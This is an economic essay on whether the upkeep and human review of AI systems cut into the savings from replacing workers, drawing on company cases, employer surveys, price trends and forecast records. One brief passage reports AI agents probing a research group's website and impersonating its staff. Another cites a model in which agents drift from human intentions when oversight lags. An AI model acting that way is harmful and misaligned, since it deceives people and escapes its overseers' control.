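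A little over a year later Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had cut customer service costs too far. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," he says in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). The company began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026). The problem was mainly the quality of service, and there appears to be no public figure for what it cost to correct.

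Klarna's accounts are much more favourable to AI than its reputation as the standard example of a firm that regretted replacing people. Fintech Takes reports that customer service and operations cost the firm $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024.

The first drop, of $47 million, came before the assistant was launched, so AI can't have caused the whole decline. The assistant may have saved up to $37 million in 2024, close to Klarna's forecast, if costs would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level, but it saved nothing if they would have kept falling as fast as before. Both assumptions are crude, because the business was growing. *Klarna’s AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024) reports that these costs fell by 14 percent in the first nine months of 2024 while revenue rose by 23 percent. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that the cost of customer service per transaction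 fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, and Klarna says that customers stayed equally satisfied.

These costs probably include the human agents Klarna still used, so they are a better guide to the net saving than the number of agents replaced. They may leave out the pay of engineers who maintain the assistant, if Klarna records it elsewhere. But Klarna's total operating expenses rose by only 2 percent in three years while revenue grew by 108 percent (Payment Expert, 2025), so any maintenance costs left out are unlikely to be large.

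Klarna also kept expanding the assistant after it changed course. In November 2025 it claimed the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). The company was still losing money at the time. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported adjusted operating income of $91 million, more than three times the figure a year earlier. However, lending and sales affect that figure far more than customer service does.

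### Commonwealth Bank's 45 posts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said an AI voice bot had reduced the calls its staff had to answer by about 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, and it emerged that calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and had put team leaders on the phones. A month later it admitted that its assessment had been wrong and let the 45 employees choose between staying and leaving with compensation.

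The bank's own figure hardly justified the cut. At 40 hours each, 45 people work 1,800 hours a week, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would free all of them only if calls averaged 54 minutes. Some of the 45 presumably had other duties, but a careful plan would have counted that work too.

One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years. According to Huxiu, she and her colleagues took over when the bank's chatbot couldn't answer a customer, and wrote correct answers that the bank used to improve it. The bank had therefore tried to dismiss someone who was maintaining its AI by correcting its errors and updating it. The reversal involved overtime, managers' time and a public dispute, and the bank doesn't seem to have calculated what these cost.

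### Ford's engineers and Meta's incidents

Ford's case is mostly about quality control, though the company often appears in lists of firms that rehired the people AI had replaced. Ford had come to rely increasingly on automated systems to check its vehicles. Charles Poon, who runs its hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its design requirements alone. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, Ford put about 350 experienced engineers to work on quality, only some of whom were former employees. Illingworth also writes that Ford had let go the veterans who used to do these checks, but offers no evidence that AI was the reason.

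Poor quality costs money through warranty repairs and recalls. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that a decline in these was saving "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Assuming a cost of $200,000 each, 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year, and they would pay for themselves if they were responsible for a quarter of a $300 million saving.

It is unclear how much the returning engineers contributed to Ford's improved quality. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 study of new cars, for the first time in sixteen years. Illingworth dates the engineers' return to June, the same month as the ranking. If that date is right, the ranked cars were built before the engineers came back, and something else had improved them.

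Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a better example of maintenance reducing the savings from AI. Huxiu reports internal data that journalists disclosed in August 2026. Changes made with AI to Meta's internal code rose 220 percent from the year before, but new features and upgrades for users rose only 36 percent. Serious technical and security incidents rose 40 percent, and the time employees spent on emergencies rose 70 percent, or about 25 percent for each new feature or upgrade. Meta had considered cutting some teams by as much as 60 percent. It laid off about a tenth of its staff in May, then cancelled a second round planned for November.

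The figures could also reflect the layoffs themselves, since people who know a system well can prevent incidents or fix them quickly. Syndio, which sells software for deciding pay, had a similar problem without any technical failure. It dismissed staff in May 2026 to become leaner, then lost several people it had wanted to keep. By August it had rehired one of the people it had dismissed.

### Who asked about regret

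Single cases can't show how common disappointment is, so commentators rely on surveys. Companies that sell services to employers ran or commissioned all the best-known surveys. Huxiu describes the ones by Careerminds and Robert Half, SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the one by SHL, and Illingworth describes the one by Orgvue.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Main result |
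| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careerminds | Career support for people changing jobs | 600 HR professionals involved in layoffs in the past year | 54.6% said the cuts weren't worth it because AI needed more supervision than expected |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | Over 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% of firms that cut posts because of AI restored the same or similar ones |
| SHL | Tests of employees' abilities | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had replaced them and the employer had asked them back |
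| Orgvue | Workforce-planning software | Business leaders | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |

The most striking figure comes from Careerminds, but as reported it combines two claims in one answer. A manager who regretted the layoffs for another reason, or who found AI hard to supervise but still worth it, would have had trouble answering. Only 8.4 percent said the reorganisation had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again.

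The Careerminds survey's figures on rehiring are more informative. Of the firms that had laid people off because of AI, 35.6 percent restored more than half of the posts and 32.7 percent restored between a quarter and a half. If the remaining 31.7 percent restored less than a quarter, the average firm restored between 26 and 60 percent. At least 40 percent of the posts cut at the average firm were therefore still gone at the time of the survey, even though people cite it as evidence of failure.

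Accounts of Robert Half's survey differ slightly. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* puts the share of firms that rehired for exactly the same roles at 29 percent, which may explain why its figure is below 32 percent. Robert Half earns money when firms hire, so it benefits if managers believe that cutting staff was a mistake. Even so, about two thirds of the firms in its survey that had cut posts because of AI had not restored them.

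SHL's 19 percent can't be right as a measure of how many Americans AI has replaced, because it would mean that AI had replaced about 26 million workers whose employers then wanted them back. That calculation uses a workforce of about 135 million, which is implied by Barrero and colleagues, who multiply their average of $2,068 by the number of private employees to get about $280 billion. The executives in the Atlanta survey said that AI had so far had little effect on employment, and expected it to reduce headcounts by only 1.2 percent over three years. SHL's respondents may have counted any job loss that somebody blamed on AI. SHL also counted invitations to return, not actual returns.

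Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies, is often quoted for its late 2025 forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring abroad or at lower pay. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's other often-quoted figure, that 55 percent of employers regret such layoffs. Orgvue had published the same percentage in April 2025, so the two 55 percent figures may well come from one survey, and citing both as separate evidence could count the same answers twice.

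Gartner, another research company, forecasts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the people they replaced with AI, and expects them to cost more than before. Forrester expects rehired workers to be paid less. Both forecasts are analysts' guesses, and Gartner's survey data are more useful. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service and support managers in October 2025, and only 20 percent had reduced headcount while adopting AI, according to TechSpot.

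### Savings in the payment records

Surveys that ask whether firms regret layoffs also miss savings that involve no layoffs. Freelancers are the clearest case, because a firm can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's records of what firms paid. The share of firms' spending that went to marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*. Engineer's Codex's *Businesses Are Replacing Freelancers with AI at a 97% Cost Savings* reports that, among the firms that spent most on AI, each dollar spent on AI replaced $33 of freelance work.

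The 97 percent saving is overstated, because payments to vendors leave out the time of the employee who now writes the prompts and checks the results. If that work takes half as many hours as the freelancer needed, at the same hourly pay, the firm saves $15.50 of the $33 instead of $32, which is still a large saving. The period also begins about a year before ChatGPT was released, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. But freelance work suits AI well, because a logo or a blog post needs no connection to the firm's systems and little maintenance once approved.

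Firms that spend heavily on AI don't generally end up with fewer employees. Ramp matched its payment records with workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms. Its *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that heavy investors in AI had 10 percent more employees two years after adopting it. Firms that are growing anyway can more easily afford AI, so the spending may not have caused the hiring. The data also can't show whether these firms would have hired even more people without AI.

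That kind of saving is easy to miss. Cohen and Mohen had planned to hire several marketing staff at about $60,000 each, but instead hired one person, at a much higher salary, who works with AI. They also describe a website that an agency would have charged $60,000 to build, which three employees made in three days with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. Their combined nine days of work would add perhaps $3,000 at $40 an hour. Both writers run companies with an interest in AI, and the agency's price was only a quote, but building the website in-house would still have saved money even if the quote or the in-house cost were far off.

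IBM, which sells AI agents, reports that its own AskHR agent answers 94 percent of employees' questions without passing them to a person. The figure shows how little routine handling is left for people, but not whether IBM saved money, because IBM does not include the cost per question. In February 2026 IBM also announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do.

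### Upkeep or poor planning

Robert Half's survey best separates the causes of disappointment, because employers gave their reasons. Forty percent said AI couldn't replace what employees knew about the business, 39 percent missed employees' relationships with other people, and 38 percent had underestimated the need for human checks and quality control. Another 35 percent were disappointed by the productivity gains. Human checking therefore makes up about a quarter of the reasons given, or a third without the productivity answer, which describes a result more than a cause. Careerminds' 54.6 percent is the highest available figure.

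As a rough estimate, upkeep explains between a quarter and a half of the disappointment that employers report, and nearly all of that upkeep is supervision. The reported reasons don't include retired models or broken integrations, perhaps because HR and hiring managers rarely see those costs. IT departments might report them.

Most of the rest looks like poor planning. Firms let employees go before finding out what they knew, or cut posts without checking the workload, as the Commonwealth Bank did. Forrester found that many companies blamed AI for layoffs they made for financial reasons, and had no proven system ready to take over the work. Maintenance can't have wiped out those companies' savings, because they didn't yet have a system to maintain.

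Underestimating supervision is also partly a planning mistake, since a firm could run the system alongside its staff for a few months and measure how long the checking takes. The firm could then estimate the cost in advance, but it would still have to pay it every year.

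## Will cheaper and more capable AI remove these costs?

That yearly cost could shrink quickly. Most of the evidence on upkeep dates from when AI models cost more and did less, so people who expect rapid job losses can fairly argue that upkeep will cost much less in a year or two. The price of any given level of AI performance is falling steeply, and AI agents can complete increasingly long technical tasks, which could include maintaining other AI systems.

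### The price of a given score

The fullest recent estimate of the fall in price is *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Over the past three years, that cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

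In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, perhaps because that model's maker can charge extra until competitors catch up. It falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to read invoices for years, so an employer who automates routine office work can probably expect a rate closer to the slower one.

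Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites figures for two sets of maths problems that range from 3.2-fold to 24.5-fold. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post also objected that AI companies are losing money, so investors are paying for part of the fall. That may be true, but it would make little difference. If prices covered all of providers' costs two years ago and cover only half of them today, the underlying cost has still fallen about ninefold a year.

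### How long a delay upkeep causes

Suppose a forecaster counts only some of the costs of an AI system, and the full cost is k times as high. All of it falls g-fold a year. If the counted cost is C today and the worker's pay is W, the forecaster expects the firm to switch when C has fallen to W, which takes

ln(C / W) / ln g

years. The full cost is k × C, so the firm actually switches after

ln(k × C / W) / ln g = ln(C / W) / ln g + ln k / ln g

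years. The forecast is therefore too early by

delay = ln k / ln g

The worker's pay cancels out, so the delay is the same for a clerk and a lawyer. If the counted cost is already below the worker's pay, some of the delay has passed.

| Full cost as a multiple of counted cost (k) | Costs fall 1.22-fold a year | 3.2-fold | 13-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 7 months | 3 months |
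| 5 | 8.1 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 11.6 years | 2 years | 11 months |
| 32.5 | 17.5 years | 3 years | 16 months |

The 1.22-fold rate is the yearly improvement in computing prices that Svanberg and colleagues assumed in 2024. Epoch AI's figure also includes gains from better models that need less computing for the same score. The last row shows the invoice example for a forecaster who counted only the $2,000 of usage and missed the other $63,000.

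This is the best argument that upkeep hardly matters. Even a forecaster who overlooked 97 percent of the cost would be off by only 16 months at the 13-fold rate, and about three years at the slowest of recent estimates. Few forecasts of job losses are accurate to within three years anyway.

### The costs that computing prices don't touch

The argument fails if some of the costs don't fall with the price of AI. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that they measure the price of thinking, while finished work also needs retries, software around the model and a person who signs off on the result. The reader expected the price of these other things to fall much more slowly.

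Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. With AI it costs $75: $40 for computing, $20 for a person to review the result and $15 for engineers to maintain the system. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper every year, it costs $3.08 after one year and 24 cents after two. The total falls to about $38, then to just over $35. It stays above $35 unless people spend less time on the task or are paid less for it.

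An employer who pays $100 for the task by hand would switch to AI today, and would keep saving more until the saving reached $65. The floor matters for cheaper work. If a task needs the same AI system but costs only W by hand, with human costs H and computing costs c, AI becomes cheaper after

ln(c / (W − H)) / ln g

years, and never does if W is no higher than H.

| Cost of the task by hand | Forecast that counts only computing | All costs fall 13-fold a year | Only computing falls 13-fold a year |
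| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | Now | 1 month | 2 months |
| $45 | Now | 2 months | 6 months |
| $36 | 2 weeks | 3 months | 17 months |
| $30 | 1 month | 4 months | Never |

For most of these tasks, the floor delays replacement by only months. But it rules out AI altogether for work that people do for less than it costs to review and maintain the AI. In the invoice example, the total cost would be $3,000 above the clerks' pay even if the model were free.

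AI could still become cheaper than workers even if the human costs fell only slowly. If people's time on the task fell by a fifth each year, AI would become cheaper than the $30 worker after about 13 months. But once computing costs almost nothing, the total cost can fall only as fast as the human part. A fall of a fifth a year is a 1.25-fold reduction, close to the rate that Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing. At that pace, AI would take between five and six years to become cheaper than a worker who does the task for $10, so upkeep could again cause delays of years.

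Catalini and colleagues predict that the human part of the cost will fall slowly, an effect they call "verification cost disease". Whether they are right depends mainly on how much of the reviewing and maintenance AI can take over.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

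The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

METR's time horizon trend seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

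Much of upkeep is software work that tests can check, so it resembles METR's tasks more closely than most office work does. For example, each of the search company Tursio's later moves to a new model took a couple of weeks, or about 80 hours for one engineer. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 80 hours around May 2027. They would reach the length of Tursio's first migration, which took perhaps 350 hours, around the end of that year.

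A firm can't rely on a repair that works half the time, though, and trying again helps only to a point. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect test to pick out the good ones, it would have completed only about two thirds of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time.

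METR also warns against treating its horizons as hours of ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are like new hires who don't know the project. An engineer who has maintained a system for years may already know which supplier's invoices caused the last failure, while an agent has to find out. METR's follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test is used.

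Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate the size of that gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon for the same models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates that OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes and that it grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

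Naam acknowledges several objections. The index he used to extend METR's results may not be ideal, and Anthropic, which has published less about its own use, may be far ahead. Some of the tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any length. The 12-minute figure is therefore probably too low for ordinary repairs, but there is good reason to expect agents to be much less reliable at a firm than on METR's tasks.

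### Agents that look after AI systems

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a direct measurement of AI doing maintenance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks used to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. They succeeded without help on 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

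Suppose that $9 of the $15 for engineers' upkeep pays for monitoring and $6 for difficult repairs. At these rates, agents would handle 79 percent of the monitoring and 25 percent of the repairs, leaving people with $1.89 of monitoring and $4.50 of repairs. Upkeep would fall from $15 to $6.39, and the $35 floor to about $26.

This assumes that engineers notice the agents' failures at no cost. If someone has to check everything the agents do, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work would, that adds $3.75. Upkeep then falls only to $10.14, and the floor to about $30. The split is invented. OpenAI's engineers work on much harder systems than an invoice reader, so agents might manage a higher share of the repairs at an ordinary firm, although it would have fewer experts to direct them.

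Agents seem less able to decide what to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that agents will take over running tests sooner than choosing them. They may still be able to maintain a firm's test set, because collecting typical invoices with the right answers is much easier than designing an evaluation for a leading AI model.

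Cheaper computing can also reduce the $20 spent on human review. Suppose a second model could check each result thoroughly for $25 today. The firm wouldn't use it, because the reviewer costs less. A year later, after the 13-fold fall in price, the same check would cost $1.92, and the firm would save money even if the check replaced only a tenth of the reviewer's time. This works only if the model catches mistakes that the reviewer would have caught.

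Reviewers may also help to automate their own work. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Codifier's Curse" for the way experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. The bank employee Kathryn Sullivan did something similar when she wrote correct answers for her employer's chatbot. A model trained on thousands of corrections should need fewer of them on familiar cases, which weakens Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking must stay expensive.

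So far there is little sign that review is disappearing from demanding work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The models may still have saved time, since an employee can correct a draft that isn't good enough to publish, but the employee has to read the draft to do so.

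### Shared and disposable systems

A provider can reduce each customer's upkeep by doing some of the work once for everybody. If $12 of the $15 in the example pays for work that a provider could do once for a hundred customers, each customer's share of that cost would fall to 12 cents. The other $3 pays for each customer's own connections and permissions, so upkeep would fall to $3.12 and the floor to about $23, without any improvement in the AI.

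Svanberg and colleagues calculated that sharing systems could have a very large effect in computer vision, but there appear to be no public figures comparing customers' upkeep before and after switching from their own system to a shared one. Providers also create some upkeep for customers whenever they retire a model.

A firm might also stop maintaining its system and have agents build a new one whenever the old one fails. In the invoice example, the firm spends $15,000 a year on set-up and a combined $25,000 a year on updating and integration repair. If it could rebuild the system every year for less than $40,000, it would save money by doing so.

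Usage, monitoring and error correction still cost $25,000 a year, and the clerks are paid $60,000, so rebuilding the system would have to cost less than $35,000 to undercut them. The original system cost $75,000 to set up, so that cost would have to fall by slightly more than half. Coding agents could plausibly achieve this for a simple system.

The calculation assumes that the new system makes no more mistakes than the old one and needs no repairs during its year of use. A firm that rebuilds also loses the small fixes that accumulated in the old system, such as a rule for one supplier's odd date format, unless its test set covers them. Some firms, such as the software company Verint, have replaced a model and ended up with a better system, but rebuilding also replaces everything around the model. Nobody seems to have compared the cost of regular rebuilding with the cost of maintenance.

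### What adds to the work

When AI gets cheaper, firms may use more of it instead of saving the money. If computing gets 13 times cheaper but an agent uses ten times as many tokens on each task, the $40 in the example falls only to about $31. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models, so a firm that always moves to the newest model may benefit little from falling prices.

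In an extreme case, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers use as much as $23,000 of computing a day for their coding agents, according to Udinmwen. At the 13-fold rate, the same work would cost about $1,800 a day a year later. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers often run several agents at once and that their total use is rising fast. This part of the increase is easy to measure because providers charge by the token, and companies such as Uber have also reported it. It is also the least worrying for an employer, who can refuse to pay for extra tokens that don't improve the work.

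More agents will also mean more systems to look after. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In a headline from October 2026, Epoch AI says the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

Capacity is only a rough guide to the number of systems in use, but it shows how total upkeep could grow. If the number of systems rose 4.6-fold and upkeep per system halved, total upkeep would be 2.3 times as high. That would create work for people who maintain AI, but replacing a clerk would be no less profitable, because a firm's decision depends on the upkeep of its own system.

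Security work can make each system more expensive to maintain. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside company's test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI wasn't running the agents and they didn't reach any private data, but it still had to investigate three separate events. An invoice system that can queue bank payments is a more attractive target than a research group's website, and cheaper AI also makes attacks cheaper. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, so the net effect could be higher or lower costs. No one appears to have measured this effect per system or per task.

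Firms also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI reports that its researchers' agents take on more complex work and succeed at it more often, while people still set priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy new systems. Harder tasks initially cost more to compute, and the results may take longer to check.

Catalini and colleagues describe keeping agents in line with what people want as continuing maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight is enough only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can check stays below a certain size. Beyond that limit, agents drift from people's intentions unless oversight becomes more effective. This result is theoretical, and no one has measured the limit for a real firm.

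When a firm automates harder work, the costs of the easier work it automated earlier don't return. A company might cut its invoice review to almost nothing and then spend more on checking an agent that negotiates with suppliers. Its total spending on AI supervision would rise, even though replacing the clerks who used to enter the invoices had become steadily cheaper.

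## How should forecasts of job losses allow for these costs?

A forecaster has to estimate how many jobs will be lost, and when, without knowing how fast the human part of AI's costs will fall. One of the best-known earlier forecasts predicted the end of a profession that is still growing, while most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious.

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction has held up fairly well. Smithsonian Magazine describes software that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance,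 and Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

The advice was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

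In radiology, growing demand hid whatever labour AI saved. Caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. If the total amount of work grew by as much, AI could have been doing a fifth of it by 2025 without reducing the number of radiologists needed. Radiologists can also spend the time they save on other parts of the job, such as advising other doctors, monitoring patients and, in some cases, carrying out procedures.

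Under American law, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. This keeps the review share for reading scans high, however good the software is.

The cost of maintaining the software probably explains little of the forecast's error, and none of the people Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes blames it. Hospitals would, however, want a lot of human checking even without the law. One former emergency radiologist read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. At that pace, assuming average pay and a ten-hour shift, each reading costs about $16. If a missed diagnosis costs a hospital $100,000, paying a doctor to check scans is worthwhile if it catches at least one such mistake in about 6,000 scans. The profession grew because of demand and radiologists' other work, and either the law or the cost of mistakes would have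 been enough to keep doctors reading most scans.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

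Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of the year, but they scored 94 percent by September.

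Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low. Updating the capability part of a forecast every year should therefore avoid the worst errors of longer-term forecasts.

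According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Stretching Mustafa Suleyman's forecast for office work in the same way would change its range from February to August 2027 to February 2027 to August 2030. But Todd's rule of thumb comes from forecasts of AI progress, so even the later date is a guess about when AI will be able to do the work, not when employers will use it.

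### Why both records can be right

AI can improve quickly while employers replace few workers, because improvement affects only some of the conditions for replacing them. A model that goes from 40 to 94 percent on hard maths problems may also read invoices more accurately, which reduces the cost of corrections. But the firm still has to connect the model to its bank, and the improvement doesn't change who is legally responsible for a payment. If AI could already read invoices well enough two years ago, most of the remaining obstacles to replacing an invoice clerk are something other than capability.

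Revenue is also a poor measure of displacement. The United States has about 135 million private-sector employees, who cost $10.8 trillion a year at an assumed $80,000 each. AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 1 percent of that, and some of it comes from consumers or from abroad. In the invoice example, however, $2,000 of AI use replaced $60,000 worth of work. At that ratio, $100 billion could replace more than a quarter of private-sector pay. Todd's revenue figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of job losses, and a forecaster needs to know what customers do with the AI they buy.

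### Why forecasters disagree about the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. People, organisations and institutions have to change before a product can spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, as it did with electricity. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes much of its upkeep.

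Daron Acemoglu, an economist, put a number on slow change in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years by multiplying three figures:

20% of tasks exposed × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% saved on each ≈ 0.66%

In experiments, AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of all costs, so the saving in total costs is 14.4 percent. Acemoglu took the 23 percent from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and applied it to every kind of exposed task. His estimate therefore depends partly on the maintenance costs of one IBM project.

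Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain rises considerably with that figure but stays modest. It would be 1.4 percent with the 49 percent from the "bare-bones" vision case, and 2.5 percent with the 88 percent that Svanberg and colleagues found for systems shared across the whole economy. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to raise labour productivity by 15 percent eventually. They use a different measure and no ten-year limit, but lower upkeep closes so little of the gap that most of it must come from disagreement about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

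Other forecasters think AI will soon take over the work of deploying itself. According to Understanding AI, the *AI 2027* report predicts that AI systems will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the models of the time took a lot of tedious work to integrate, whereas an AI that could use a computer like a remote employee would need much less. Firms might still be fitting older models into their work when such an AI arrived, so the economic effect of AI could increase suddenly.

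If Aschenbrenner is right, employment data would show little until shortly before the jump he predicts, so slow adoption today is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it appears. The hours that firms spend on integrating, checking and repairing each system would be better evidence. If those hours fall steeply as models improve, AI is beginning to deploy itself. The little evidence available is mixed, since OpenAI's agents handle most routine monitoring of training runs but fail at most complex repairs.

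### How many firms use AI

Official surveys show rapid adoption but limited use. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI ranged from 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), citing the same survey, puts the share at 25.0 percent of establishments by early December. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that use among firms with ten or more employees had risen from 12 percent in late 2023 to 35 percent.

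| | United States, winter 2025–26 | United Kingdom, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest firms | 17% (under 20 employees) | 28% (under 10 employees) |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 30% | 49% |

(The US figures come from Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The two surveys ask different questions.)

Most of this use is shallow. Only 10 percent of the British firms using AI say they use it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per user has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the American survey and found that 66 percent of users rely on AI only to help people with tasks. Among firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number. About 90 percent of the businesses invited to take the survey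 didn't respond, and the ones that did may differ from the rest.

Firms have become good at predicting their own AI adoption over the next six months. TechInformed describes a US government paper that compared firms' expectations with what they did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. By December 2026, however, adoption was 2.3 points ahead of what firms had predicted. Forecasters can check their near-term estimates against firms' plans, but those plans don't show how much work firms will hand over to AI.

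### Why other firms hold back

The reasons firms give for not using AI depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the reasons of firms with no plans to use AI, in a state where results closely match the national ones. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by AI World and the AI Council at BCCI, reports European Union data on firms that had considered AI but weren't using it.

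| Reason for not using AI | North Carolina firms with no plans to use it | EU firms that had considered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 18% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 70% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 53% |
| Unclear legal consequences | – | 54% |
| Cost | 7% | 38% |

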